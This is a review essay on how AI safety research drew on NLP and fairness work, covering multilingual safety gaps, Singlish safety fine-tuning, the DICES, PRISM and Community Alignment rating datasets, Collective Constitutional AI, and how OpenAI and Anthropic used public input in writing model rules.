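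The study resembles the 2021 work on GPT-2, which also found that making a model safer had greater drawbacks for minority speakers. Yoon and colleagues discuss *Rejected Dialects* in their overview of earlier work, but not the 2021 paper. The two studies make claims about different groups of speakers and different kinds of training, so the newer one isn't a rediscovery. But the earlier paper would have been a natural precedent for a question they call "understudied".

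### Why the language gap arose

A lack of exchange does not explain the gap very convincingly, because Yong and colleagues found it at NLP's own conferences too. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, describes the dominance of English as a continuation of long-standing trends in NLP. If safety researchers had copied common practice in NLP, they would have copied its preference for English too. The people who exposed the gap also tended to read work from several fields. Wang and colleagues searched NLP, security and AI research for suitable tests, and *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) cites studies of inequality between languages alongside safety papers.

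There is more evidence that scarce data causes these failures. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 3% of the examples used to fine-tune Llama 3 were in languages other than English. Fine-tuning is further training after a model has learned to predict text. Lemofouet and colleagues also list a shortage of preference data from native speakers among the main causes. However, more data doesn't always help. In a Hindi study they cite, 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

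Transferring safety between languages is technically difficult even when data is available. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports an experiment with Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, translated into several languages. Training in high-resource languages reduced harmful answers, but training in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement, probably because the model was too weak in these languages to begin with. *MPO* (2025) found that three open models preferred safe answers over unsafe ones less strongly in languages with fewer resources. Its method uses the stronger preference in English as a guide for the other languages, and Lemofouet and colleagues report that it outperformed standard RLHF.

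Commercial priorities are harder to study, since companies rarely explain which languages they invest in. Yong and colleagues found reports of multilingual safety work for only five leading models. The Qwen3 experiment suggests that a developer's priorities matter. In the released model, made by a Chinese company, the safety cost in Chinese was within two points of the cost in English. In the copy that the researchers trained without extra attention to Chinese, it was 16 points lower, much like the other languages. The models also differ in size, so the comparison isn't clean, but it fits the idea that safety training works in a language when the developer puts effort into it.

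These causes reinforce each other. A company that expects little revenue from a language will collect less data in it, and the lack of data makes transfer harder.

### Was there a fix that developers missed?

The strongest evidence that the gap could be fixed comes from Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. Lim and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's government technology agency, took a model built for Southeast Asia that had no explicit safety training and fine-tuned it on 25,000 examples based on posts from local forums. The share of toxic answers to unsafe prompts fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, while refusals rose from 9.3% to 99.6%. The model wrongly refused only 1.0% of safe prompts.

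Lim and colleagues claim a 99% reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%. The true figure may be in between. Only 0.4% of the answers were not refusals, so at least 8.3% must have been counted as both refusals and toxic answers. The toxicity detector probably flagged polite refusals that repeated an offensive word.

Each possible fix can now be held against the test for avoidable cost, with 2022, the year of InstructGPT and ChatGPT, as the deadline.

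| Possible fix | Available by 2022? | Did it work later? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell raters a text's dialect | Yes, since 2019 | It reduced "offensive" labels, but nobody seems to have tested it on a reward model |
| Translate English safety data | Yes, in principle | Little or no improvement in low-resource languages |
| Tell the model to think in English first | Published in 2023 | 42% fewer unsafe answers from ChatGPT outside English |
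| Train on local examples | The method was, but the Singlish data date from 2024 | A large improvement in Singlish |

None of them clearly passes. Training on local examples comes closest, because ordinary fine-tuning, which OpenAI had already used for InstructGPT, reduced the share of toxic answers in Singlish to 9.8%. Someone could have collected similar data in 2022, but people would have had to write the example refusals, because GPT-4o, which wrote them for the Singlish project, did not yet exist. OpenAI already knew, without help from another research community, that models learn from examples, but it had not decided to pay for examples in more languages. Singlish also shares much of its vocabulary with English, so success there is weak evidence that the method would work for Twi or Amharic.

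The leading companies could answer part of the question by publishing how they narrowed the gap after 2023. If they mainly added safety examples in more languages, they could probably have protected many users sooner. If the improvement came from larger models that understand more languages, talking to NLP researchers earlier would have made much less difference.

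## Projects that combined the traditions

The communities were never completely separate. For example, researchers who studied rater disagreement helped write Google's LaMDA paper. Several later projects combined the communities' methods much more fully. These projects are the best evidence of what exchange produces, although nobody can know what the same people would have done without it.

### Many judges of one chatbot's safety

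The first of these projects grew directly out of LaMDA. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot into unsafe answers, a standard method in AI safety. The idea of asking many people with recorded backgrounds to judge the results came from NLP and fairness research, where Aroyo, Prabhakaran and Díaz were already well known. The paper cites both literatures, including Davani and colleagues' models of individual raters and work on automated red-teaming.

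DICES has two parts. In the first, 173 raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, providing 60 to 70 judgments per conversation. In the second, 123 American raters each judged all of another 350 conversations, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. The researchers excluded 19 of these 123 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 judgments per conversation, compared with the three to five that most projects collect.

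A safety expert at Google also labelled the 350 conversations. The expert's label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. A safety team with only the expert's labels would not have known how contested its standard was, while a team that relied on the majority vote would have passed many conversations that its own expert considered unsafe. The data don't show who was right. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so part of the gap may come from their better knowledge of company policy rather than from different values.

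In *Building AI for the pluralistic society*, a later account of this research, Davani and Prabhakaran (2025) trace DICES to their 2021 call for publishing individual raters' labels. They report that South Asian women were 53% less likely than white men to rate a conversation as safe. They also describe D3CODE, a sister dataset in which more than 4,000 people from 21 countries judged whether sentences were offensive. Cultural differences in these judgments were partly due to individual moral concerns, especially about care and purity.

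### Who gives the feedback, and on what

DICES covers only safety. PRISM extended the approach to the kind of general preference data that developers use for RLHF. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent Britain and the United States. Participants described themselves and their values in a survey and then talked with 21 language models, often about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, each linked to a participant's profile.

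Kirk, Röttger, Vidgen and Hale had earlier criticised "alignment" as an empty signifier. PRISM follows their descriptive approach and sets no guidelines for what makes an answer good. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety, helped pay for annotation.

Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone, which ordinary preference data could not have shown. They repeatedly drew small panels from the American sample, let each panel pick its favourite model, and measured how the rest of the sample rated that model. Panels of men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Panels of 100 white people chose models that did slightly better on average than those chosen by representative panels, but non-white participants were worse off.

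Model rankings also shifted with the participants' location. One model fell seven places in Asia and another rose seven in Africa. But Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people produce very noisy rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. They also stress that no model won a majority. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45% chance of being the favourite among four, compared with 25% for each model if all four were equally good.

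Linking the survey to the conversations also showed that what people said they wanted from a model was only weakly related to how they rated actual answers. A company that only surveys the public could therefore reach different conclusions about the same people than one that only collects ratings.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026, first posted in 2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, a team mostly from Meta, identify a weakness in PRISM that its creators did not test for. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led the study of contested preferences.) Raters can only choose among the answers they see. If a grieving user would like a reply that mentions faith but every answer on offer is secular, the user's choice can't reveal that preference, however carefully the researchers recruited their raters.

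Zhang, Milli and colleagues combined a cross-cultural survey with a test of models. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in total, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests, which the researchers had written or edited to differ along two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. Nearly all the answers that 21 models gave in English were secular and self-expressive, and the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

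The 41% is the share of people whose average choices were at least as secular and self-expressive as the models' answers, so it doesn't mean that the other 59% disliked the models. The main analysis also leaves out every case in which a participant preferred a Llama model's normal, unedited answer, which was always one of the four options.

The effect on preference data is still large. When four answers were sampled in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer. The other 85% could not be used to learn who prefers traditional answers. If the rate were the same for every request, about 4% of single answers would be traditional (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15). Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%.

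Zhang and colleagues then trained models to favour particular values, using requests from PRISM. Training hardly worked with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. When they used the deliberately varied answers from a single model, the trained models beat the untrained ones in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that variety makes a preference easier to learn, but it doesn't show that people would like the trained models better.

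The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The team calls it the first preference dataset in which several people judged the same prompts, although MultiPref already had four raters for every pair. Community Alignment has at least ten raters for 2,582 of its prompts, which allows researchers to study disagreement much more closely.

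Safety researchers had the training methods, and cross-cultural researchers had the survey dimensions. Either group alone would probably have missed that the answers offered to raters obscured the differences that surveys find.

### Principles chosen by a public vote

While people judged answers in these projects, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) let members of the public write the rules. It built on Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which the model that gives the feedback follows a written list of principles, the "constitution". Anthropic ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, and the team published the results at FAccT, the main fairness conference. The team included Esin Durmus, who had worked on both of the best-known opinion surveys of language models.

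A sample of 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region, used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered offensive or irrelevant, 275 remained. Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, one about twice as large as the other. The score of a statement s was

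GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B),

and the cut-off was about 0.72.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The formula is stricter than majority rule. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree, about 86% of all participants agree, but the score is 0.67 and the statement fails. If 86% of each group agree, the score is 0.74 and it passes. The objection is still partly right, because the formula protects only groups that Polis detects. If the dissenting 14% all belonged to one religious minority spread across both groups, the statement would still pass.

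About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same:

- **Ability.** The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics.
- **Stereotypes.** On a test that asks questions with too little information and checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes, the public's model was less biased on all nine social dimensions.
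- **Harm.** The models' ratings differed by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this measure "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in a table, so it is unclear which model did better.
- **Political opinions.** On OpinionQA, the public's model was two to three points *less* representative of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

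The last result is a good reason not to judge public input by opinion surveys alone, because people may want a chatbot that doesn't share their opinions. Survey researchers would have counted the change as a loss, although it followed from what participants had asked for.

The bias result is promising but comes from a single pair of models. The researchers also made many choices themselves, including which statements to remove, where to put the cut-off and how to reword the rest. They did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution.

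### Does keeping disagreement make a better model?

NLP researchers had long argued that developers should keep raters' disagreements in the data, but few had tested how this affects a chatbot. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did so in November 2025 in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They combined the fairness question of whose ratings to use with perspectivist methods and standard alignment training. They cite all of the projects described so far except the one with Polis.

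The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated them on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than distances on the five-point scale.

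The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness when trained on ratings from liberal rather than conservative participants, or from white rather than Black participants. One possible reason is that people who are more easily satisfied identify fewer problems for a model to correct.

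The way of handling disagreement made a bigger difference:

| What the model learned from | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement is 53% more effective than a majority vote. But averaging worked about as well as keeping every rating, and an average doesn't preserve disagreement. It does still reflect the minority's rating, which a majority vote discards. If three people give a 5, a 5 and a 1, the majority vote is 5, while the average rounds to 4. The result is therefore good evidence against majority votes, but weaker evidence that a model benefits from information about how people disagreed. The poor result in the last row may reflect too little data, since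 raters agreed fully on only about 260 of the 1,761 answers.

GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' toxicity, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Even so, the study used a single standard to measure success, although it was about the standards of many people. Nobody asked the different groups whether they preferred the models trained on their own ratings.

### What reached the companies' own models

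OpenAI has brought public input into the rules for its products, and Mitchell Gordon connects this work directly with the older research on raters. He led *Jury Learning* and is one of the four core contributors named in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). Another is Sandhini Agarwal, who three years earlier co-authored the InstructGPT paper, which did not cite *Jury Learning*.

OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to rank four answers to each of a set of prompts on sensitive subjects. It generated three of the answers to represent different opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o. The first round of Community Alignment used nearly the same design, with three varied answers and a default one from Llama. The two projects appeared in the same year and OpenAI names no source for its design, so the designs may have been developed independently.

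OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. The ranking model had also learned from human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, including one on political content for a broad audience. It declined or deferred proposals on political content tailored to particular people and on erotica.

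OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes public input as one of several sources of changes. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from different departments approve the final text. It also acknowledges that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Public input has therefore contributed to the rules for a deployed system, but nobody has shown how much it changed what users see.

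The influence is harder to find at Anthropic. The company's documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, mentions one principle, on respect for disability rights, that came from the experiment with Polis. The current constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, dates from January 2026, and its lead authors are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, both at Anthropic. The company describes the document as the final authority on how Claude should behave and says it sought feedback from external experts and earlier Claude models. Its announcement mentions no survey or vote. Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy.

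The change in format may be part of the reason. The earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, so a publicly chosen principle could be added to it. The new one is a long explanation of Anthropic's reasoning, which is much harder to put together from votes on single sentences. People could still vote on particular questions that the document has to settle, such as how far Claude should defer to a user's wishes.

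### Objections to participation

People who are asked for their views may still have little power over the result. Kirk and colleagues call participation in their own project "thin" because the people whose feedback makes RLHF work rarely share in the profits. OpenAI's participants neither saw nor approved the final proposals, which the company lists as a limitation of the study. Participants in the Polis vote had the most influence, since their votes largely determined the text of a constitution, but the resulting model was an experiment.

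OpenAI argues in its defence that participants judged single answers and could not weigh effects on society, such as large-scale political manipulation. That is a fair reason for a company to reject some proposals, provided it explains why. It doesn't justify denying the public a say in which questions OpenAI asks, or a way to appeal. OpenAI did publish its data, so outsiders can at least check how it interpreted the answers.

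Projects that sort people by demographic group face a different criticism. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues argue that values depend on the situation. They draw on feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social position affects what they know. Two people may both value fairness but mean different things by it, and one person may rank it differently at work and at home. A model that learns what "women" or "conservatives" prefer would miss these differences and could turn a loose tendency into a stereotype.

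The projects' own data support the criticism. Within each group that Ali and colleagues compared, agreement about toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In DICES, Latino raters agreed with each other most by one measure, and white raters did by another. Aroyo and colleagues reply that they use demographics as a proxy for experiences that are hard to measure directly. This seems a good reason to record people's backgrounds, but not to let a chatbot guess a user's values from their race or gender. Without such records, nobody could discover that a model serves one group worse. Arzberger and colleagues do accept that people who share a culture or location often have values in common.

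The hardest objection to accommodating every view concerns safety, because some people want a chatbot to insult minorities or help with something dangerous. Kirk and colleagues ask whether some feedback should count as illegitimate, and note that people can also want things that harm themselves. Ali and colleagues reply that inclusion makes models safer, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity the most. But their comparison of men and women shows that the outcome depends on who is included, and in DICES a majority of the crowd accepted many conversations that the expert rejected.

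The usual answer is to let values vary only within fixed limits. Davani and Prabhakaran suggest that universal baselines, such as human rights, may sometimes be desirable. OpenAI separates hard rules, which no user can change, from defaults, which users can. The hard rules protect against the worst requests, but OpenAI also says that public proposals are less likely to succeed when they affect higher-level rules, so the public has least influence over the rules that nobody can opt out of. If Gabriel is right about overlapping consensus, this caution may be excessive, because people with different values agree most readily on protections against harm. Even so, people can agree that a chatbot should do no harm and still disagree about whether a particular conversation is harmful, as the raters in DICES did.
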